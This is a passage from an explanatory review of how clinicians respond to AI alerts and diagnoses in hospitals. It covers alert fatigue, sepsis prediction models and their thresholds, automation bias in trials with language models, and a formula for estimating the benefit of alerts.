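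Much of the evidence comes from older, rule-based alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a review that found override rates between 49% and 96%, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites rates above 90% for drug alerts. An override can be the right decision, so these rates don't prove fatigue, although people often read them that way.

In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers checked 382 drug alerts against the patients' records and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant, so doctors missed little by overriding these alerts. The share among all alerts was probably higher, because the researchers had picked 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs that may be unsafe for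 patients with weak kidneys, but reviewers judged only 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate. A high override rate can therefore reflect either sound judgement or neglect.

### Too many alerts

Ancker and colleagues analysed how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City responded to about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts between 2010 and mid-2013. The reminders suggested care such as vaccines, cancer screening and diabetes tests. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

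Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, with acceptance 30% lower for each additional reminder. If a clinician who gets three per visit accepts 20%, a similar colleague who gets four would accept about 14%. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference, which suggests that the number of reminders mattered more than how busy the clinician was.

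But ignoring reminders may be part of the reason some clinicians receive more of them, since a dismissed reminder about an overdue vaccine may well fire again at the next visit. The kidney alerts have a similar problem. The 40 doctors who each triggered more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among the rest, but some may have triggered so many because they kept renewing the same prescriptions.

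Some evidence on AI warnings comes from TREWS. Among sepsis patients who were not yet on antibiotics, clinicians evaluated 80% of alerts within three hours. They were less likely to do so when there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours, while many new admissions had no clear effect. Yet clinicians who did evaluate an alert were no more likely to dismiss it after a day with many alerts. A high volume of alerts seems to have made clinicians less likely to look at them in time, but no more sceptical of those they looked at. A study that counted only confirmations among evaluated alerts would have missed this effect.

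The total also depends on how many systems send alerts to the same person. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park (2026) describe the night shift of Susan, a fictional nurse whose story is a composite of real nurses' experiences. While she is checking a patient, a virtual nurse tells her to go to another room, where a patient is at risk of falling. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI. A composite can't show how common such shifts are, but it does illustrate how a nurse might get too many alerts even when each product sends a tolerable number, which studies of single products miss.

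### The same alert again

About a quarter of the New York reminders and nearly a third of the drug alerts were repeats for the same clinician and patient within a year. Acceptance of reminders was 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats.

What a clinician did the first time strongly predicted what they did later:

| Response to the first alert | Later reminders overridden | Later drug alerts overridden |
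|---|---|---|
| Overrode it | 87.9% | 99.9% |
| Accepted it | 51.9% | 58.4% |

Some of these clinicians may have stopped reading the alert. Others may have had a lasting reason to override it, for example that the patient keeps refusing a vaccine or has taken two interacting drugs for years without harm.

Clinicians could also become desensitised to a type of alert, whether or not it is repeated for the same patient. If so, they should respond most when the alert is new and less as the months pass. Ancker and colleagues looked for this pattern in six newly introduced reminders and found it in only one, for flu vaccination in patients over 65. They think the more likely reason for that decline is that patients seen late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. They also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from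 about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so desensitisation may occur with some alerts. Nurses' responses to COMPOSER held steady over five months, but each nurse received fewer than two of its alerts a month.

### When most alerts are wrong

The effect of false alerts is harder to isolate. Ancker and colleagues could not check more than a million alerts by hand, so they used repeated alerts as a proxy for uninformative ones. They suggest that clinicians may match their response rate to the chance that an alert is worth acting on, which is called probability matching.

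This habit would make clinicians miss many ill patients if they did not also distinguish true alerts from false ones. In the earlier example, a hospital's model sends 160 true alerts and 490 false ones. If clinicians responded to a random quarter of them, to match the positive predictive value, they would reach only 40 of the 160 ill patients. The TREWS clinicians did far better than this because they confirmed true alerts much more often than false ones.

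*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Staff sometimes ignored alarms that could have signalled real deterioration. In some cases, they disabled alarms because nurses had previously been unable to keep up with them.

### The Epic Sepsis Model and its successor

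Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarises an influential outside evaluation from 2021. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%), and about seven of every eight patients it flagged did not have it (a positive predictive value of 12%). Clinicians would have had good reason to learn to ignore alerts that were wrong this often.

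Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own patients. By August 2025, organisations representing 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model would flag 60% of the patients who developed sepsis. The positive predictive value was 7% to 14% for the old version and 13% to 26% for the new one.

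| New version, at 60% sensitivity | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Threshold score (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

The new model is clearly better, but 74% to 87% of the patients it flags still do not develop sepsis. Hospitals also can't copy each other's settings, because a score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at the other three (last row).

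The second and third rows differ so much because the second counts each patient once, however many times the score passes the threshold, while the third counts every score. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, made the same comparison at three Boston-area hospitals, using a version that had not been retrained locally. They found six false alerts for every true one when they counted patients, and 24 when they counted predictions. The second figure is closer to what a nurse would experience if the hospital silenced no alerts.

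### Why warnings are more exposed than diagnoses

An early warning system scores every patient around the clock. On a ward with 30 patients, a model that updates every 15 minutes produces 2,880 scores a day. In Michigan, about 4% of the scores that were not followed by sepsis within 12 hours were above the threshold. At that rate, the ward would get about 115 false signals a day. Many would come from a few patients whose scores stayed high, so the hospital has to decide which signals to turn into alerts.

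The event the model predicts is also rare. Only 2% to 6% of the visits in the table involved sepsis, and far fewer patients develop it in any given 12 hours. A diagnostic tool usually has an easier task. The software that looks for blood clots in the lungs checks each scan once, after a doctor has judged it worth ordering, and about one in ten of those scans shows a clot.

These advantages depend more on when and how often a tool runs than on whether it names a disease. A diagnostic tool that checked every patient's record each hour would have the same problem as a sepsis warning. MedGuard checks every outpatient prescription, but it raised alerts on only about 2% of them.

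### What moving the threshold does

A hospital can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold, but the model will miss more patients who are ill. The table below uses the earlier example of a hospital with 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have or will develop the condition. The middle row is the original example, and the other two rows use invented but plausible figures for the same model.

| Threshold | Ill patients flagged | Ill patients missed | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
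|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 120 | 80 | 147 | 45% |
| Middle | 160 | 40 | 490 | 25% |
| Low | 180 | 20 | 1,176 | 13% |

As the threshold falls, each additional ill patient found comes with more false alerts. Lowering it from high to middle finds 40 more ill patients but adds 343 false alerts, or about nine for each additional patient. Lowering it from middle to low finds only 20 more and adds 686 false alerts, or about 34 each.

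Alert fatigue makes the low threshold even worse. If clinicians grew used to false alarms and acted on 80% of true alerts at the high threshold, 70% at the middle one and 50% at the low one, they would treat 96, 112 and 90 ill patients respectively, so the most sensitive setting would help the fewest people. Nobody has measured how steeply acceptance falls as an AI model's threshold is lowered, which means a hospital can't yet calculate its best setting this way.

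With real models, hospitals may have to choose between missing patients with sepsis and sending many false alerts. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. They used a statistical rule to choose a threshold that balanced sensitivity against false alerts. Out of every 1,000 visits, the model would have flagged about 24 of the 29 patients with sepsis, along with 187 without it.

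### Doctors who stopped opening Shaked

Acceptance can also fall sharply when a tool is accurate and does not interrupt anyone. Shaked is a decision support system built on several large language models at Rambam, a hospital in Israel. Researchers tested it for four weeks in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had access to it, and published the results in *Nature Medicine*. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the study covered 1,138 patients and that expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Yet doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

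Each additional hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open Shaked by 28%. If the effect is constant, a doctor with a 70% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 39% chance after four hours and 14% after eight.

Yesil attributes the fall in use to exhaustion. Exhaustion could plausibly explain the decline within a shift, although doctors may also have more patients to handle by then. It doesn't explain the decline over four weeks, because doctors start each new shift at hour zero. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or doctors learned which cases Shaked helped with. Their odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

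This is disengagement from an optional tool rather than alert fatigue in the strict sense, because doctors had to choose to open Shaked and its outputs were nearly always appropriate. But an appropriate output can still be redundant, and a tired doctor has little reason to open a tool that usually confirms what they already planned to do.

The study also doesn't show whether doctors tire of warnings sooner than of diagnoses, because the usage figures don't separate the two. AFORAM, a group that supports the hospital, reports in *Rambam-Developed AI System Identifies Hidden Medical Emergencies* (2026) that Shaked suggests diagnoses and treatments and also alerts doctors to patients who could deteriorate quickly.

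Clinicians can also disengage from alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant said the alerts at their hospital were not effective and staff did not rely on them, "so there’s no fatigue involved there". A survey that measured only how tiring the alerts were could give this hospital a good score.

### Sending fewer alerts

Removing useless alerts to reduce alert fatigue can raise the acceptance rate without changing how clinicians respond to the alerts that remain. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after irrelevant alerts were retired. Suppose the pharmacists received 1,000 alerts and accepted 70. If the hospital retired 500 that they would have overridden anyway, they would still accept 70, or 14% of the remaining 500. The acceptance rate would double and the pharmacists would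 save time, but the patients' treatment would not change.

In New York, clinicians who had overridden a drug alert accepted only about one in 1,000 of its repeats, so a hospital could mute those repeats with almost no loss. Muting repeated reminders would lose more, because clinicians accepted about one in eight of them, and some of those presumably led to useful care.

Sepsis warnings are riskier to mute because a patient's condition can change within hours. If Mrs Novak's hospital had muted her alerts for eight hours after the doctor clicked "not sepsis", the message at half past three would not have appeared. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the model's ability to rank patients by risk fell from a modest 0.62 to 0.53, where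 0.5 is no better than chance. They think early false alerts often silenced the model just before patients became ill. But clinicians never saw these alerts, so the simulation could not count any benefit from a nurse watching the patient more closely after the first one.

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes other options, such as ranking alerts by severity or using machine learning to suppress those that a particular doctor tends to override. Single-hospital studies have shown that these are feasible. Learning from overrides is risky, though, because reviewers disagreed with most of the sampled overrides of kidney alerts, and a system trained on those responses would learn to hide warnings that doctors should have heeded. Some hospitals instead pay dedicated teams to filter alerts before they reach the doctor.

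### Showing alerts without interrupting

A passive display, such as an icon on the patient list, avoids interrupting clinicians at a bad moment. TREWS used one, and clinicians evaluated most of its alerts. But the hospitals also worked hard to promote it, and no ward received the same alerts as pop-ups for comparison.

Without that effort, clinicians may overlook a passive warning. The 12 clinicians who reviewed simulated sepsis cases did not mention the risk score until an interviewer asked about it, and Shaked's users increasingly left it unopened. Whether a warning should interrupt clinicians probably depends on how urgent and how accurate it is. An interruption is easier to justify if half of the alerts are right than if one in eight is.

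### A second model that hides doubtful predictions

Another approach is to train a second model, called an auditor, to identify predictions that are likely to be wrong and hide them from clinicians. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* tested this in a computer simulation using emergency department records from two US medical centres. One model predicted at triage which patients would die or need intensive care, and another predicted at discharge which would return within 30 days.

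The researchers took the clinicians' original decisions from the records and simulated their responses to the AI. The simulated clinicians accepted a prediction only if the predicted risk was higher than they had thought. They always accepted such predictions for older patients and those with complex or severe illness, and 20% of the time for everyone else.

The table gives the results at Vanderbilt, one of the centres. Each figure is the chance that the decisions ranked a patient who had the bad outcome above one who did not.

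| | Triage | Discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Clinicians alone | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Clinicians shown every prediction | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Clinicians shown predictions that passed the best auditor | 0.78 | 0.91 |

At discharge, the clinicians were better than the model, and showing them every prediction made their decisions much worse. The auditor prevented almost all of this harm by hiding some of the predictions. At triage, the model was better than the clinicians, so hiding some of its predictions removed useful advice. A hospital would therefore need to know whether the clinicians or the model perform better at a task before installing an auditor.

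The simulation also left out fatigue by assuming that clinicians accept the same share of predictions however many they see. Its results can therefore show whether hiding doubtful predictions protects against bad advice, but not whether it would make clinicians respond more to the rest. Real clinicians might trust the remaining alerts more, but they might also take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe.

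## When do clinicians accept outputs that are wrong?

Automation bias tends to cause different errors with diagnoses than with warnings. A wrong diagnosis mainly leads to errors of commission, because a doctor who accepts it may stop looking for another. A false warning is less likely to mislead in this way, since the doctor still has to find out what is wrong with the patient. The bigger danger with a warning system is omission, because the system covers every patient on the ward and staff may come to treat the absence of a warning as a sign that a patient is safe.

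Researchers have measured errors of commission far more than errors of omission, because they can give doctors a wrong diagnosis and count how many adopt it. When the software stays silent, there is no response to count. To measure omission on a ward, researchers would have to find the ill patients the software missed and compare how quickly doctors recognised the illness with and without the software.

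The absence of an alert is some evidence against the condition. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, 40 of the 9,350 without an alert have or will develop it, so their risk is 0.4%, compared with 2% for all patients. But among the 1,000 patients whom doctors already suspected of having the condition, the model raises no alert for 650, of whom 80 are ill. Their risk falls from 40% to about 12%, which is still well above the level at which a blood test is worth doing. The absence of an alert is therefore most dangerous when it leads doctors to dismiss a suspicion they already had.

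### Hiding a model's mistakes

Sarah Jabbour led two experiments on acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer meet the body's needs. The cause may be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination of them. In the earlier experiment, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians' diagnostic accuracy started at 73%, according to The Hospitalist. A standard model's predictions and explanations raised it by 4.4 percentage points, while a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

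Clinicians using a biased model did badly even when explanations showed that it was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Hiding the wrong predictions might work better. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician treated three written cases without AI and then six with a model's predictions for the three possible causes. A random half saw every prediction. For the rest, the message "the model defers to you" replaced all the wrong predictions and a few correct ones. These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that the message could replace either a prediction that the patient had the condition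 or a prediction that the patient did not.

The table covers only the conditions for which the researchers had marked the prediction as one to hide.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions removed almost all of the extra overtreatment but none of the extra missed treatments. If a patient had pneumonia and the model was wrong about it, the hidden prediction was that pneumonia was unlikely. Clinicians missed the treatment about as often when they saw "the model defers to you" as when they saw the wrong prediction. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the condition was absent. Or the conditions still on display may have come to mind more easily.

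Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool at work, but by only two among those who had. Experience with such tools may help, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians. The researchers also did not design the study to compare these groups.

The experiment casts doubt on simulations of auditor models, which assume that clinicians fall back on their own judgement whenever a prediction is hidden. It also tested hiding under unusually favourable conditions, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A hospital would have to guess which predictions were wrong.

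This experiment only partly tests how clinicians respond to a warning system's silence. The clinicians knew that the model had withheld a prediction, and they could still see its other predictions. A ward warning system displays nothing for most patients, and a nurse may not think about it until an alert appears. Clinicians might read more or less into an explicit message than into an empty screen, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

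### Agreement is not always automation bias

Clinicians can agree with a wrong output because they made the same mistake themselves. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue samples with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of those (77.5%). In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had changed from a correct diagnosis to the model's wrong one, so the 77.5% figure overstates automation bias.

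The pathologist was already wrong in at least 81 of the 120 readings, so at most 39 correct diagnoses could be lost. The 12 changes therefore mean that pathologists gave up at least 31% of the correct diagnoses that the model contradicted. The ear-disease study in Seoul also found that correct diagnoses were lost, but few of them because of the model's errors.

The effect was much larger when researchers first built up trust in the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists when the suggestion was wrong, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experiment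 shows how strongly radiologists can defer to software when conditions encourage it, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in ordinary practice, where errors may be rarer and either easier or harder to spot than the invented ones.

### Faulty advice from language models

Language models can give a wrong diagnosis along with fluent reasons for it. A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians on six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's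 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the faulty advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The faulty advice was wrong in three of the six cases. If those errors didn't affect scores in the other three, scores in the cases with errors must have been about 28 points lower. However, no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show how many of the physicians given wrong advice would have reached the correct diagnosis alone. Part of the gap could come from the loss of correct advice and not from harm done by the wrong advice.

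Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by recording each physician's own answer first. They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites sources for its answers. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, 46 dermatology physicians gave an answer, saw CORA's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

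When physicians had started with a wrong answer and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 64% of the time. When they had started with the right answer and CORA was wrong, they gave theirs up 35% of the time. So their acceptance was selective, but far from perfectly so. It depended heavily on the sources:

| | Judged at least one source supportive | Judged no source supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
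| Own answer right, CORA wrong: gave up own answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Relying on the sources was generally sensible. When most of the physicians rating a question thought a source supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. But a wrong answer can also come with a source that seems to support it, and a doctor who checks that source then becomes more confident in the error.

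According to the abstract, perceived support "increased" the adoption of correct advice, but the design cannot show cause and effect because the researchers did not randomise the sources. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. The 65% also comes from only 23 decisions.

Language models may help less experienced doctors more than experienced ones, but may also harm their judgment more. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a study of rare blood disorders, correct suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

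### Labels that outweighed patients' recoveries

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would discover a model's errors by watching what happened to their patients. In two online experiments, 105 and then 118 physicians treated 60 fictional patients with a fictional disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly responsive to a new drug and half as less responsive, but the drug worked equally well in both groups. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

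In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly responsive | Labelled less responsive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
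| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' decisions helped to hide the first error. They treated fewer of the patients labelled less responsive, so an average physician would have seen about 14 of those 30 patients recover, compared with 19 of the 30 labelled highly responsive. This difference made the labels seem right. A physician could only discover the error by comparing treated with untreated patients within each group.

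That explanation doesn't work as well for the useless drug, since about 21 patients in each group would recover whatever the physician did. But the average physician would have seen about 16 recoveries after treatment in one group and eight in the other. People often judge a treatment by how many patients recover after taking it and overlook those who recover without it. The physicians seem to have done the same.

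It is unclear how much of this is automation bias. No group saw labels from a human or another non-AI source, and Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in members of the public with labels not described as coming from AI, so doctors might trust any official-looking classification. They also knew nothing about the disease and did not know whether the AI had been tested. Relying on it at the start was therefore reasonable, but it is harder to defend how little changed after they saw evidence from 60 patients. Physicians' attitudes to AI and their opinion of its reliability, measured only in the first experiment, did not predict how strongly they followed the labels.

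The labels predicted a response to treatment, so they were neither early warnings nor diagnoses. But the same process could hide a warning model's faults. If nurses check flagged patients more often, they will find more illness among them, and the model will appear more accurate than it is.

### Who gives the first opinion

One proposed safeguard is to make clinicians commit to an opinion before they see the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of whether this order matters. It gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4, which compared the physician's reasoning with its own and criticised both. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary references, and then revised their answers after seeing the AI's.

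Physicians scored 75% with ordinary references alone, 82% when the AI came second and 85% when it came first. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (the plausible range ran from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 in favour of AI first). The trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points, so it could have missed a smaller one. Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference.

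This study is weak evidence about wrong outputs because the researchers planted no errors and the AI alone scored nearly 90%, so following it was usually a good idea. After physicians saw the AI's second opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases but rose in 36%.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) studied 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people who diagnosed skin conditions with AI help. The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. But even the physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, especially if it came with a language model's explanation.

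The two results are compatible if seeing the AI's output first makes clinicians more likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong. Suppose that when clinicians and the AI would disagree, one of them is always right, and that seeing the output first raises acceptance by ten percentage points. In 100 disagreements where the AI is right 80 times, clinicians would correct eight more errors and abandon two more correct answers. If the AI is right only 40 times, they would correct four more errors and abandon six more correct answers. Whether clinicians should see the output first would then depend on how accurate the AI is when they disagree with it.

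Asking the clinician first can also bias the AI's output if the software has access to the clinician's answer. In a sample of cases, Everett and colleagues checked whether all three of a physician's initial diagnoses also appeared in the AI's list. They did in 48% of cases when the AI had received the physician's list, but in only 3% when it had analysed the same cases without it. The AI's output shifted towards the physician's view even though its instructions were to analyse each case independently first. A tool meant to flag diagnoses that look wrong should therefore produce its own diagnosis before it receives the doctor's.

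### How doctors can both ignore AI and follow it too far

Danish physicians gave an AI test result much less weight than an equally accurate dipstick, and a third of them barely used the AI result, whereas radiologists followed wrong suggestions on most mammograms. The same person can make both errors, because both come from difficulty in telling good advice from bad. The physicians who used CORA failed to adopt a correct answer in 61 cases and replaced their own correct answer with a wrong one in 17. Underuse was more common mainly because CORA was usually right when they disagreed with it.

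Clinicians sometimes accept wrong outputs more often than they reject correct ones. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted a wrong output in 49 cases and distrusted a correct one in only five. Studies that plant many errors will find a lot of over-reliance, but if the model is accurate and the doctors are cautious, most of the mistakes will be neglect of correct outputs.

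The studies also differed in ways that should affect how readily doctors defer to AI. The Danish physicians were judging a familiar infection, had already written down their own estimate, and knew that the tool often raised false alarms. Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. The physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* had no knowledge of the disease and saw the AI's label before every decision. Doctors probably follow AI most when they have little evidence of their own, see its answer first, and have reason to think it reliable. No experiment has varied all of these together, so this conclusion rests on comparing studies that may also differ in other ways.

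How hard an output is to check probably matters too, but the effect is less predictable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to verify. Yet many of the Danish physicians ignored an output they couldn't verify, and TREWS users were more likely to dismiss true alerts when patients had few visible signs. Doctors may have apparent evidence against a warning when the patient looks well, but nothing to set against a diagnosis when the disease is unfamiliar. If so, clinicians will tend to ignore correct early warnings and put too much trust in wrong diagnoses of conditions they seldom see.

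Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases or stored images. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of language-model support used fixed text, while doctors in practice are still gathering information when the advice arrives. They can examine the patient again or wait for a test, which may help them catch errors, but they also have less time and more interruptions.

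### What regulators ask for

The FDA's guidance on decision support discusses automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. It is stricter about specific outputs and urgent decisions, where clinicians have less opportunity to weigh alternatives. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also names automation bias. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, developers will have to design those systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this tendency and can disregard or override an output.

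Knowing that AI can be wrong is unlikely, on its own, to stop clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and were free to ignore ChatGPT, but faulty advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the effect.

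## How does acceptance change the benefit, and how can it be measured?

A patient benefits from an alert only if the alert is correct, the clinician had not already spotted the problem, the clinician acts on it, and the action helps. Acceptance is only one of these conditions, so a hospital can raise its acceptance rate without helping more patients.

### A formula for the benefit

The benefit of an alert system equals the number of correct new alerts, times the share of them that clinicians act on, times the gain from acting, minus the number of wrong alerts that clinicians act on times the harm of each. In symbols:

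B = (N × a × g) − (F × b × h)

N is the number of correct new alerts, a is the share of them that clinicians act on, and g is the average gain per patient treated. F is the number of false alerts, b is the share of them that clinicians act on, and h is the average harm per needless treatment. Redundant alerts do not appear in the formula because clinicians were already investigating or treating those patients, but they still count towards the acceptance rate.

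Suppose that at the hospital with 650 alerts, 100 of the 160 correct alerts are redundant. That leaves 60 correct new alerts and 490 false ones. The hospital counts an alert as acted on if a relevant order appears in its log afterwards. This happens after 80% of the redundant alerts, 40% of the correct new ones (24 alerts) and 25% of the false ones, for an overall acceptance rate of 35%. Clinicians would have placed the orders that followed redundant alerts anyway, but the hospital can't tell this from the log. If treating 100 new cases averts five deaths, treating the 24 new cases averts 1.2.

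Suppose also that needless antibiotics kill one in every 500 patients who receive them. The table shows what happens when clinicians accept more of each kind of alert.

| | Acceptance rate | Deaths averted, ignoring harm | Deaths averted, net of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 35% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Clinicians act on all redundant alerts | 38% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Clinicians act on 60% of new alerts | 37% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
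| Clinicians act on 50% of false alerts | 54% | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The benefit is smallest when the acceptance rate is highest. The only change that saves lives raises the rate by two percentage points, which a hospital could easily mistake for random variation. The result also depends on how dangerous the treatment is. If needless treatment killed one patient in 100 instead of one in 500, the alerts at the starting point would cause slightly more deaths than they prevented.

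Five deaths averted per 100 new cases may be optimistic. Dutta and colleagues cite research that links each hour of delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in mortality. If that increase is relative and caused by the delay, and 15% of patients would otherwise die, treating 100 patients three hours earlier would avert fewer than two deaths. For the 24 patients in the example, that would be about 0.4 deaths averted.

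Clinicians also can't act on alerts they never look at. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023. If the staff in the example acknowledged new alerts at that rate, at most eight of the 60 patients could be treated earlier, however good the alerts were.

### How many alerts it takes to help one patient

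The number needed to benefit is the number of alerts clinicians must check to find one real case, multiplied by the number of real cases they must treat for one patient to benefit. In the example, there are about 11 alerts for each new case, and clinicians must treat 20 new cases to avert one death. That gives 217 alerts for each death averted if clinicians act on every new case. If they act on only 60% of new cases, the number rises to 361, and if they act on 40%, it rises to 542.

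Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, applied this kind of calculation at Stanford Hospital. Their model estimated each patient's risk of dying within 12 months. Doctors would then offer high-risk patients advance care planning, a conversation about the care they would want if they became seriously ill. The researchers valued the outcomes using healthcare costs, mainly because an earlier trial had measured them:

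| Average cost per patient | With the conversation | Without it | Effect of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation appropriate | $28,613 | $37,085 | Saves $8,472 |
| Conversation not appropriate | $14,970 | $11,646 | Costs $3,324 |

On these figures, the conversations save money if they are appropriate for more than 28% of the patients who have them. This calculation includes only costs, not what patients gain from the conversation, but the same method would work with a measure of comfort or of unwanted treatment avoided.

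The researchers then simulated what can prevent a correct flag from leading to a conversation. Some patients refuse, some go home before anyone can talk to them, and doctors have time for a limited number of conversations a day. The service admitted an average of 9.4 patients a day, and a palliative care nurse's review suggested that the conversation was appropriate for 29% of them, or nearly three a day. If doctors have time for only one, correct flags for the other two bring no benefit.

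Jung and colleagues found that limited capacity and early discharge could greatly reduce the benefit, but following up with patients after discharge recovered some of it. A low rate of action therefore doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians distrust the model. A hospital that assumes distrust might pay for training when it needs more staff.

### Counting only the alerts that come in time

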